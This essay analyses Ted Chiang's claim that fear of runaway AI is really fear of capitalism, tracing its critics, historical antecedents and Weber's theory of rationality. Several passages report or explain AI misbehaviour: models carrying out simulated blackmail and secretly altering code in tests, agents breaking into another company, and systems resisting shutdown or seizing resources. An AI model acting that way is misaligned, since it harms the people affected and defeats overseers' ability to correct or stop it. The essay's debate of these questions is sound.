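# Does fear of runaway AI displace criticism of capitalism?

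## The argument and the five claims inside it

In March 2021 the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang remarked on a podcast that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." The idea is that people who dread a runaway machine really dread the companies that would own it. The remark has since become a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence. Both critics of the technology industry and some people who take the warnings seriously use it, but they do not all mean the same thing.

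In The Ezra Klein Show's *Ted Chiang*, the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein had asked Chiang why so many technologists and philosophers worry that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chiang replied that most anxieties about technology concern "how capitalism will use technology against us", giving layoffs and cost-cutting as examples. As a test, he proposed imagining that the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought a new technology would frighten people much less in that world.

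Chiang answered a question about extinction by talking about employment because he doubted the extinction scenario. He told Klein that software was still simpler than an amoeba and would advance slowly. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay from the same period in which Chiang argued against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that programs will design better programs without end. Someone who finds the extinction scenario plausible will get little from the Denmark test without a further argument, since living in Denmark would not protect anyone from a machine that kills everyone.

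The remark spread quickly as a quotation. The weblog Kottke.org soon posted it under the heading *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. Klein returned to it in a 2023 Times column, which Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He amended it in two ways, writing that governments can also turn AI to frightening ends and that most fears about capitalism are really fears about our inability to regulate it.

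In August, Sanders and Schneier (2026) quoted Chiang's line in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* and tried to separate its two halves. In their example, an AI assistant for doctors could free each doctor to spend longer with patients, or the managers of the practice could give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. Which of these happens will depend on market incentives. Chiang has kept to his view. In October he told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, for *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), that he can easily see how AI helps capital against labour, but can hardly see how it would do the reverse.

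### What people who fear AI are afraid of

Several specialized terms describe the fear that Klein asked about. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues an objective different from what its makers, or the people it affects, want. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. The worst outcome would be *existential*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

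*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) retells a popular illustration of runaway AI that Elon Musk gave in 2017. Someone sets an AI the task of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to do the job better, and eventually the way to get the most strawberries is to destroy civilisation and turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. The AI does not hate people, but they die as a side effect.

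The reasoning behind the story is more plausible than the strawberries make it seem, though Chiang notes that most people find the story absurd. If a system plans ahead and ranks its options by how many strawberries each will yield, it will favor options in which nobody can switch it off, because those in which somebody does yield few strawberries. It will do this even though it has no wish to live and nobody programmed it to defend itself. Klein's column tells the same story with paper clips, the standard example in the field, and there the machine copies itself onto every computer it can find. The system will also favor options that give it more money, electricity and computing power, since these make almost any goal easier to reach. The same reasoning applies if the goal is cancer cures or quarterly profit instead of strawberries. Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for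 this tendency of systems with very different final goals to arrive at the same intermediate ones.

The reasoning depends on the assumptions that the system understands its own situation well enough to foresee a shutdown and that its objective has no effective stopping point. Engineers could try to build in limits, but they don't write a modern AI's objective line by line. They train the system on examples and rewards, and it may end up pursuing something other than what they rewarded.

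Researchers have seen this in practice only to a limited degree. *Why are companies unable to do anything*, in Eastern Eye, recounts experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models carried out simulated blackmail and secretly altered code. Anthropic treats these controlled tests as early warnings, but nothing in them resembled an AI covering the planet in strawberries.

### Why the dispute flared up in September 2026

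On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight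 that the figure was "not unreasonable". Such warnings were already years old, and Prospect asked why a junior researcher's posts had made such an impact. It guessed that they were the final straw for an already uneasy public. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Critics of the industry responded with an older complaint. The linguist Emily Bender objected in Prospect that the news treats insiders as the experts and labels everyone else a sceptic.

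Hubinger's number is a personal estimate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one, so a percentage from a man with Hubinger's title sounds like a measurement when it is not. That objection to the number is fair, but it doesn't change the fact that a person responsible for the safety work holds the belief and says so. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

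### What the critics mean by capitalism

In its ordinary sense, *capitalism* is an economy in which private owners hold the firms, most people work for wages, and firms compete for profit that they reinvest. Denmark is capitalist by that definition, so Chiang's test compares one kind of capitalism with another. When he spoke to Klein, he referred to "the mode of capitalism that the U.S practices", in which employers can use a new machine to shed workers who have little to fall back on. Other critics mean the whole system, including the welfare state. Taxes and social insurance might cure the problem if it is the American variety, but would only soften it if it is production for profit as such.

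People also shift between blaming firms and blaming the system. Roughly, a criticism concerns the firm if better managers would stop the harm, and the system if they would soon do the same thing because investors would otherwise leave or a competitor would overtake them.

Coxon's posts contain both kinds of criticism. He said that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, which is a complaint about a particular company. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and raced anyway, because they believed that no one else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads this as a trap. It is usually called a *multipolar trap*, in which competitors each do what all of them would prefer that none did, because whoever abstains loses. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat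 a rival, but that he worried about what the pressure would do later, so his criticism of the system is partly a forecast. It is also not obviously a criticism of *capitalism*, since governments can race too.

### Five claims

Chiang's sentence is so short that it can be read as making at least five different claims, and when people repeat it, they often switch from one claim to another without noticing.

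The *projection claim* is that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies. Chiang made this claim in his 2017 essay. It concerns where a belief came from, so the evidence for it is biographical and historical, such as who first voiced the fear, whether they had ever run a business, and whether people far from Silicon Valley arrived at it on their own. This evidence would not settle whether the belief is true, because executives could be projecting and still be right.

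The *likeness claim* goes further. It is the claim that capitalism already is the kind of misaligned system that people fear AI will become. Testing it requires looking at how firms behave. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it an *externality*, and the telling cases are externalities that persist for years after everyone knows about them. Klein's column contains evidence for and against the claim, since he calls alignment problems a permanent feature of capitalism but then praises the way governments have made air travel and food safe. The claim also depends on how close the likeness has to be, because a corporation, unlike an AI system, consists of people who can refuse an order, or resign and tell the public why.

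Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a version of the *displacement claim*, that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention and effort away from corporate harm. In a passage that Prospect quotes, he writes that governments lose sight of where the real power lies if they build regulation around "a future fantasy". Researchers can partly test the displacement claim by counting news stories, hearings, grants and bills before and after a burst of alarm. It is harder to work out what the same journalists and legislators would otherwise have done, and the total amount of attention may not be fixed.

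The *interest claim* is that AI companies gain from warnings about their own products, perhaps because investors hear "this could end the world" as praise, or because strict rules would keep smaller rivals out. Relevant evidence includes valuations, sales and laws in the wake of a warning, and what the person giving it stood to earn. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios, in remarks carried by Mint, that he left Anthropic after four months with no stock because employees must stay six months for it to vest. This removes an obvious motive for Coxon, but it does not show that Anthropic lost anything, because a company can profit from a sincere warning.

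Finally, the *dependence claim* is that AI is dangerous mainly because capitalist firms are building it. Hedges gives a strong version when introducing a discussion of AI in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, saying that the greatest risk is the "military-contracting capitalists" behind the technology rather than the technology itself. The natural way to test the claim is to compare developers with different owners. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with public computers and hydropower. Apertus is good evidence that a change of owner can change how a developer handles copyright and energy, but it provides no evidence about whether a public laboratory could keep control of a superintelligence.

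The word "dangerous" is also ambiguous here. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI could corrode liberal democracy even if it works exactly as intended, by speeding up the concentration of capital. The dependence claim is close to true by definition for that kind of danger, but it is much more doubtful when applied to loss of control, where it is a claim about engineering as much as economics.

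None of the five claims depends on any of the others. Suppose executives do see their own habits in the machine, but ordinary law keeps their companies in check, the press covers wages as closely as extinction, every warning loses them customers, and a state laboratory would run the same risk. Then projection is true and the other four claims are false. Suppose instead that the fear began among mathematicians who had never run a business, and that it neither benefits the companies nor distracts anyone, while corporations keep polluting rivers that no parliament can make them clean up. Then only the likeness holds. Displacement can be true by itself because a legislature sits for a limited number of days, and even sincere alarm about AI can fill them. Interest can be true without displacement if a warning raises a company's valuation while critics of business get as much of a hearing as they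 ever did. And if private firms cut short tests that a public laboratory would finish, AI is more dangerous in their hands, even if nobody is projecting anything and each warning loses them a sale.

People combine the claims in odd ways. In 2017 Chiang accepted the projection and likeness claims but rejected the idea that technology companies spread the fear as a deliberate ploy; he thought the doomsayers were probably sincere. Coxon comes close to the dependence claim and denies the interest claim. The dependence claim presupposes a real danger, whereas people often use the projection claim to suggest that there is none, so anyone who asserts both must mean a different danger in each to be consistent.

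### Two conclusions

People usually use these claims to support one of two conclusions. The first is that society should dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe and deal with present harms. Prospect leans this way, listing job losses, stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the industry's power, and noting that none of these requires a machine able to wipe out humanity. The second is that society should tackle AI risk and corporate power together, because the same companies are the source of both.

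The five claims don't justify dismissing the fear of runaway AI, because a person could accept all of them and still not know whether an AI could escape human control. When Chiang sets the extinction scenario aside, he relies instead on his doubts about the intelligence explosion. If anything, the likeness claim weakens his case. A society that has failed to hold corporations to public purposes, even though people staff them and courts can fine them, has some reason to doubt that it can control an AI that is faster and less familiar.

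People who want to tackle runaway AI and corporate power together also need to defend their position, since a measure that helps with one problem may do nothing for the other or make it worse. The temporary ban on improving models that Coxon suggested would restrain both the companies and their systems. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power over everyone else, but it might also increase the risk of runaway AI by adding competitors to the race.

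## The claim that technology executives fear their own reflection

Chiang made the projection claim at length in December 2017, more than three years before his remark to Klein, in the BuzzFeed News essay that retells Musk's strawberry story. He suggested that a surprising number of technologists take the story seriously because Silicon Valley's technology companies, which they already know, behave like the strawberry picker.

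### The argument of the 2017 essay

Chiang first compares how start-ups and the imagined AI grow. A start-up hopes to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, and the strawberry picker succeeds in doing so. His example of this attitude is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Start-ups and the imagined AI are also both free from outside control. In 1996 John Perry Barlow published a manifesto telling governments that they had no jurisdiction over cyberspace, and Chiang thinks technologists have treated this as an axiom ever since. When they discuss a runaway AI, they likewise assume that no off switch would work.

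He then argues that superintelligence need not look like this. The idea is so vague, he writes, that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for people to follow. If so, the picture Silicon Valley chose is evidence about the people who chose it.

Psychologists use the word *insight* to mean recognising one's own condition, as when someone with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity could not step back and ask whether its current course was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and presses them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides."

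The essay closes with the saying, made popular by the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, that people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Chiang adds that technologists imagine the world ending *through* capitalism, in an unchecked form disguised as a superintelligent AI, and so have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He wants companies to have the moment of insight that the AI never has, and to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it completely. In a later conversation with the artist Kurant in *Technological Futures* (Chiang and Kurant, 2024), he answered the saying with the novelist Ursula Le Guin's remark that the power of capitalism seems inescapable, but so did the divine right of kings.

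### How Chiang's argument changed

In 2023 Chiang wrote an essay comparing AI with McKinsey, a consulting firm that companies hire to cut their costs. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) reproduces a central passage. Chiang asks readers to suppose that engineers have built an entirely obedient AI that repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions. Many researchers dream of such a system, but he thinks it could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because corporations would be giving it instructions. He argues that building an AI that offers only benign solutions wouldn't help either, and compares it to starting a consulting firm with principles. The largest companies would keep hiring McKinsey, because its advice does more for their share value.

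This argument depends only on what companies will buy, not on anyone's unconscious. It would hold even if every executive in California were modest and unafraid of AI. That makes it a stronger criticism of business than the 2017 essay, but it is also further from Musk's worry, because Chiang assumes that owners can control their AI and Musk was afraid of an AI that nobody can stop.

Chiang took the same position two years later. When Crockett (2025) raised "the alignment problem" in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Chiang replied that he disliked the phrase because he was not sure it named anything beyond the old problems of how to be a good person and how to build a good society. He did not like the idea of ExxonMobil having an AI that did exactly what its owner asked, and he thought ExxonMobil would never buy one that did what was best for the world regardless of what its owner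 asked.

In that interview Chiang neither repeats nor withdraws the projection claim, but he has lost confidence in corporate insight. He tells Crockett that ExxonMobil's executives were almost certainly taught the golden rule as children, but that he sees little sign of it in what the company does. He no longer expects capitalism to solve the problems it creates, and he would be more hopeful about technology if society could stop technology from making a few people extremely rich. In Princeton CDH's *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* he describes capitalism much as the paper-clip story describes the machine, saying that capitalism's goal is "to turn the entire world into a widget factory" and that AI is a powerful tool for doing it.

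Chiang also seems more suspicious of the industry's motives than he was in 2017. Back then he thought the doomsayers were probably sincere, and pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most use for a distraction, was complacent about AI. In a more recent festival interview, Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, he calls companies' talk of thinking machines a smokescreen for their pursuit of power over people. But there he is discussing the suggestion that machines might think better than their users, which is a sales pitch rather than a warning of extinction, so the two statements are compatible.

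### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang's 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He accepts much of the comparison between corporations and future superintelligences. He calls both non-human optimisers, which pursue one quantity and ignore everything else people value, and he puts evolution and electoral politics in the same class. An earlier essay of his, "Meditations on Moloch", had already blamed competition in general, not capitalism alone. He objects to what Chiang infers from the comparison.

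Calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole is no reason to doubt that black holes exist. Alexander finds Chiang's inference even odder than that doubt would be, because corporations and the imagined AI work in similar ways. A fusion power plant would likewise resemble a star because both run on fusion, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that fusion power is therefore impossible.

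Alexander's account of optimisers also undercuts Chiang's argument about insight. People at Facebook know that their users enjoy meaningful offline friendships, but the company does little with that knowledge because it has no incentive to. A superintelligence could likewise understand that people do not want a planet of strawberries and disregard it. Chiang conceded that the people in charge of corporations are presumably capable of insight. If an organisation full of such people can carry on regardless, intelligence does not guarantee that a machine would stop and reconsider.

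Alexander then turns to the diagnosis of *projection*, which in psychology means attributing one's own trait to other people to avoid thinking about it in oneself. He is reluctant to assume it even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He gives the example of a woman who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then be shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them.

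Explanations of this kind are also too easy to invent, as Alexander shows by applying the method to science. By this method, superstar physicists such as Einstein imagined super-stars that suck up everything around them because they help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

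The parody is funny because readers know that astronomers and biologists have independent evidence for black holes and the double helix, so no psychological story is needed to explain their beliefs. The case for a runaway AI in 2017 consisted mostly of arguments and thought experiments. When there is little direct evidence for a belief, it is more reasonable to ask where the belief came from. Alexander comes close to admitting this in another parallel, where a writer dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities worry about it and Hollywood behaves badly. He says this looks sillier than Chiang's essay only because people are already convinced about the climate. But a century of measurements convinced them, and the case for a runaway AI had no comparable evidence.

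### Where the fear came from

Alexander's remaining objection is that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did.

The fear of runaway AI is much older than today's technology executives. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes 1940s newspapers warning that "the controlled monster", a room-sized computer, could become "the monster in control". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told a BBC radio discussion programme that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

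Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the worry in close to its present form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. One of his examples is a machine that plans a war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* notes that much of this overlaps with current discussion of AI risk. It also quotes his comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water for him and nearly drowns. In a 1964 passage reprinted by The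 Marginalian (2019), Wiener wrote again about the difficulty of having to ask an "inexorable machine" the right questions in advance.

Wiener does not fit the projection claim well, because he was a critic of business. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that the answer to automation was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he went to trade union officials to explain what was coming. In an excerpt from the book that Radical Notes published as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he laments that scientists can only hand their discoveries to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an abrupt end to the demand for repetitive factory labour. He feared both what employers would do with obedient machines and what machines would do if they pursued the wrong goal, and he did not treat either fear as a disguise for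 the other.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He called it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful on the whole, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine soon. Researchers today worry that his condition about control may not be met.

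The idea therefore already existed when Bostrom and Yudkowsky began developing it around the turn of the century. Neither ran a technology company, but both were closer to Silicon Valley than "Oxford" and "Chicago" suggest. In the 1990s both took part in an internet mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, and Californian libertarians were prominent on the list. Yudkowsky's research institute later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and took donations from the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander is right that executives did not invent the fear, but its modern version developed among people who shared some of the executives' outlook.

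Fiction offers mixed evidence too. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the threat from artificial beings back through Butler to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and forward to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). In the play, a company mass-produces artificial workers, named after the Czech word for indentured labour, who rebel and wipe out humanity. Fear of the machine is hard to separate from fear of the factory owner in this story, as Chiang would expect.

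### Whether Chiang was arguing about AI at all

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay. One commented on his post that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, arguing that it is dangerous for the kinds of reasons technology billionaires give for fearing AI. On that reading, Chiang was not trying to show that AI is safe, so it hardly matters that the likeness fails to show it. Another reader thought Chiang had merely used Musk's fear as a lens and was neutral about AI itself, or perhaps complacent.

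This defence has some merit. The essay ends by asking companies to change, and Chiang says he is far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence. The headline that Alexander was answering, *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*, is poor evidence against the defence, because editors usually write headlines and BuzzFeed News also ran the essay under the title about Silicon Valley's worst fear. Chiang told Crockett that he had not picked the title of one of his later essays.

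But Chiang makes more claims about AI than the defence accounts for. He writes that the doomsayers' sincerity "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and he thinks their fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He says that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and gives the technical reason that engineers are a long way from a robot that can walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. That reason is weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not need a robot's physical skills.

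His claim that superintelligence could take almost any form is also about AI, and two of Alexander's commenters used it to argue against him. One said that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to think that most of them are safe to live with. The other discussed the harmless mathematician and said that if he cared only about theorems, he would turn other people's atoms into more of his own brain. This is instrumental convergence again, and it gives a reason unrelated to anyone's personality to expect something like the strawberry picker.

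Alexander told his commenters that he would answer a direct argument about AI if Chiang ever made one. Chiang made one in 2021, in the essay against the intelligence explosion that Olsen describes. That argument concerns whether programs could keep improving themselves, so its soundness doesn't depend on Musk being a businessman. In the 2017 essay, Chiang uses the fear of AI to make a point about companies, as the defenders maintain, but he also uses the companies to explain the fear away, as Alexander complained.

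### Projection as a debunking argument

It is usually a mistake to reject a belief because of where it came from. Logicians call this the *genetic fallacy*. For example, benzene is a ring, even though the chemist August Kekulé said the idea came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail.

Sometimes, though, a belief's origin does matter. If a man's bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms whatever he puts on it, he should stop trusting it, even though he may weigh 70 kilograms. Philosophers call the corresponding argument about beliefs a *debunking argument*. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), by Guy Kahane, gave it a standard form. If people hold a belief because of a process that does not track the truth, the belief is unjustified unless they have other grounds for it. Chiang's claim fits this form. On his account, executives think that an AI would stop at nothing because they would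 stop at nothing themselves, and they would think so whether or not it were true.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this claim could lower someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a runaway AI at 5 per cent, and then learns that many executives fear one. If she thinks their alarm is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 per cent. If she then finds out that the executives would have been just as alarmed in either case, she should go back to 5 per cent. She should not go to zero, because discounting their testimony gives her no evidence against the danger.

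To get even that far, a critic needs to show that the executives' habits produced their belief. If they did, the most ruthless executives should be the most frightened. But Zuckerberg, whose company had the motto "Move fast and break things", was one of the calm ones. Musk had also recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014, three years before he gave his strawberry example, so he may have found the argument persuasive. Chiang himself points to another possible source when he tells Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that Musk and Zuckerberg have clearly read a lot of science fiction and taken the wrong lessons from it. Perhaps Musk's habits made him receptive to what he read, but Hawking and Chalmers, who had no start-ups to grow, were receptive too.

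A critic also needs to show that the habits mislead. Chiang makes the projection claim and the likeness claim in the same essay, but the more accurate the likeness is, the less the projection claim undermines the fear. If corporations do behave like the strawberry picker, an executive who expects an AI to behave that way is generalising from a case he knows well. Someone who has watched a growth target crowd out everything else in a company full of decent people may be a better judge of what a fixed objective can do than someone who has not.

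Even if both points held for executives, the argument would not explain why anyone else believes in the danger. People who worry about runaway AI today include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who devoted the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures to AI, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Hinton spent years in the industry, and Prospect explains the fears of people like him differently. It accuses the technology's makers of implying that AI is so dangerous because their own special genius produced it. Vanity may explain a maker's fear better than ruthlessness does, but it can't explain Hawking's, because he did not help make AI.

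A list of famous names is a poor sample, and the people on it did not all reach their views independently. Many of them have read the same few books, and technology fortunes have paid for much of the academic research on AI risk. Public opinion doesn't settle much either. Sanders and Schneier cite a Pew survey from June 2026 in which Americans said, by a wide margin, that AI is moving too fast and will have a negative effect on society. That complaint is broader than fear of runaway AI, and some of it may have come from the executives themselves. A better test would be to survey AI researchers about catastrophe and sort their answers by employer and shareholdings.

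Turing and Wiener are stronger evidence against this claim than anyone alive who worries about AI, because internet companies did not exist yet and could not have caused their fear. A critic might reply that everyone in an industrial society projects its values onto machines, but then Chiang would too, and his calm about superintelligence would need the same kind of explanation as Musk's alarm.

### Scenarios and remedies

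Projection is better at explaining the details of what people fear. Čapek, writing in the age of mass production, imagined a rebellion of factory-made workers. Wiener, writing during the Cold War, imagined a machine that sacrifices the country to win a war game. Turing, an academic, imagined machines sharpening their wits by talking to one another while people struggled to follow. Musk talked about something that grows until it has the whole market. Alexander's warning about resemblances applies to this list too, and nothing obvious in Bostrom's life accounts for paper clips. Still, people plausibly find a danger more vivid when it resembles something they deal with every day, and executives may therefore spend more time on an AI that conquers than on one that slowly makes institutions worse.

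The same goes for remedies. Chiang remarked that inventing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry, and he complained to Crockett that people discuss alignment as if a better algorithm would solve it. In 2015 Musk acted on his fear with an entrepreneur's solution, helping to found OpenAI. Coxon said that people at Anthropic race because they believe no one else would act responsibly. A debunking argument has some force here, because a founder may well favour founding something whether or not it is the best response, and other people have good reason to discount his enthusiasm. But it does not explain why Musk, in the 2017 speech that Chiang quotes, also urged the governors to regulate AI before it was too late.

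Whether executives like Musk are projecting has no bearing on whether a machine with an open-ended goal would resist being shut down. Engineers can study that question in a laboratory by giving a system such a goal and trying to turn it off.

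## Weber and the Frankfurt School on means that crowd out ends

Chiang's complaint that capitalism presses people to replace their own judgement with the market's is about a century old. Max Weber (1864–1920), a German scholar who helped to found sociology, studied how calculation had come to govern business, law and government in the West. The Frankfurt School, a group of mostly Marxist philosophers around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, later turned his findings into a criticism of modern reason as a whole. These writers wanted to know how a society can get better at choosing means while losing the ability to discuss what the means are for. Reasoning about efficient means without examining the choice of ends is usually called *instrumental reason*. Their work offers the most developed theory for anyone who wants the likeness claim to be more than an analogy.

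### Formal and substantive rationality

In *Economy and Society*, the first part of which appeared in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1947), Weber distinguished two ways an economy can be rational. An economy is *formally* rational to the extent that people can and do express their decisions in numbers. It is *substantively* rational to the extent that it provides for people in a way that meets some standard of value. Weber did not specify the standard, so a socialist who judges by equality, a monk who judges by piety and a nationalist who judges by military strength may well disagree about the same economy.

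Weber's main example of formal rationality is capital accounting, in which a business compares the money value of everything it owns at the start and end of a period. Suppose a baker begins the year with ovens, flour and cash worth 100,000 euros and ends it with 110,000. Her profit is 10,000, which she can compare with the return on a café or a government bond. An investor who knows nothing about her bread can make the same comparison. The next year the baker switches from cheap loaves to wedding cakes and makes 15,000. This is a better year in formal terms. Neighbours who lived on the cheap loaves may disagree, but their hunger affects her accounts only if they have money to spend. Weber made this point when he wrote that production for profit follows purchasing power rather than need.

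Weber thought that profit and need sometimes aligned. In his view, the preceding decades suggested that formal and substantive rationality coincided fairly well if the standard was providing a minimum level of subsistence for as many people as possible. But whether they coincide depends on the standard, and accounting cannot determine which standard to use.

Exact accounting also depends on a particular kind of society. Herbert Marcuse of the Frankfurt School highlights Weber's bluntest statements about this in an essay in *Negations* (Marcuse, 1968). Weber writes that capital accounting at its most rational "presupposes the struggle of man with man". People without property take part because they and their families would otherwise risk going without provisions.

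### The cloak and the shell

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber asked why anyone would spend a lifetime making money without stopping to enjoy it. His answer began with Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save. They took steady, successful work as a sign that they were among the saved, and because their religion discouraged luxury, they reinvested their profits.

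At the end of the book, Weber describes how this way of life became compulsory. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter had said that care for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak that could be thrown off at any moment. Weber writes that fate turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse* (a casing as hard as steel). The Puritan wanted to work in a calling, but his descendants have no choice. A manufacturer who ignores the rules of the market loses his business, and a worker who ignores them loses his job, whatever either believes about God. Weber thought this might go on until people had burned the last ton of fossil fuel. Historians have long disputed the religious part of his story, but his conclusion depends only on the observation that people now have to accumulate whether or not they see any point in it.

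The American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated Weber's German phrase as "iron cage" in 1930, and his version stuck. Douglass (2016), in *"Shell as Hard as Steel" (Or, "Iron Cage")*, stresses that the cage is Parsons's image, not Weber's. Parsons may have had in mind the man in an iron cage in John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Some scholars have thought Weber did too, but *Weber, Goethe, and the Nietzschean Allusion* (1983) argues that Puritan writings had little effect on him.

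The choice between "cage" and "shell" matters because a prisoner in a cage still wants to get out, whereas an animal grows into its shell. Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, takes Weber to mean that capitalism remakes the people who live in it. Steel also suits this reading because people make it, whereas iron is an element. Weber described this change in Vienna in 1909, in remarks now available as *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization*. He said that calculation was turning every worker into a small cog, who came to feel like one and asked only how to become a bigger cog.

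### Why bureaucracy is hard to dismantle

Weber used "bureaucracy" to mean a body of trained, salaried officials who follow written rules and keep files, in large companies as well as governments. He counted it among the hardest social structures to destroy, partly because of what officials know. Permanent officials outlast ministers and have the files and the training, so in the long run they usually get their way. No single official can stop the bureaucracy, since each controls a small part of it and depends on it for a salary and a career. The public also comes to rely on the uninterrupted work of these offices for food, wages and transport, until abolishing them is no longer a serious option.

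For these reasons a conqueror or a revolutionary government usually replaces only the people at the top and keeps the officials, who go on working much as before. Weber therefore described bureaucracy as a means of power of the very first rank for whoever controls it, rather than as something that pursues its own plan against its rulers.

### From Lukács to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács often visited Weber's home in Heidelberg, according to the introduction to Weber's *Political Writings*. He later became a communist and combined Weber's account of calculation with Marx's account of the commodity. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), he used the word *reification* to describe how people experience relations among themselves as things with their own laws. A fall in wages results from what employers, workers and customers do, but the worker experiences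 it as a natural event. In the factory, managers divide his job into timed motions until his own judgement counts only as a source of error. Lukács thought that judges, civil servants and journalists were subject to much the same process. Each calculates skilfully within a narrow specialty but nobody oversees the whole, so a society full of exact calculation still has crises that surprise everyone. He expected workers to recognise reification, because a worker who has to sell himself as a commodity can discover from his own case that there is a person behind the commodity.

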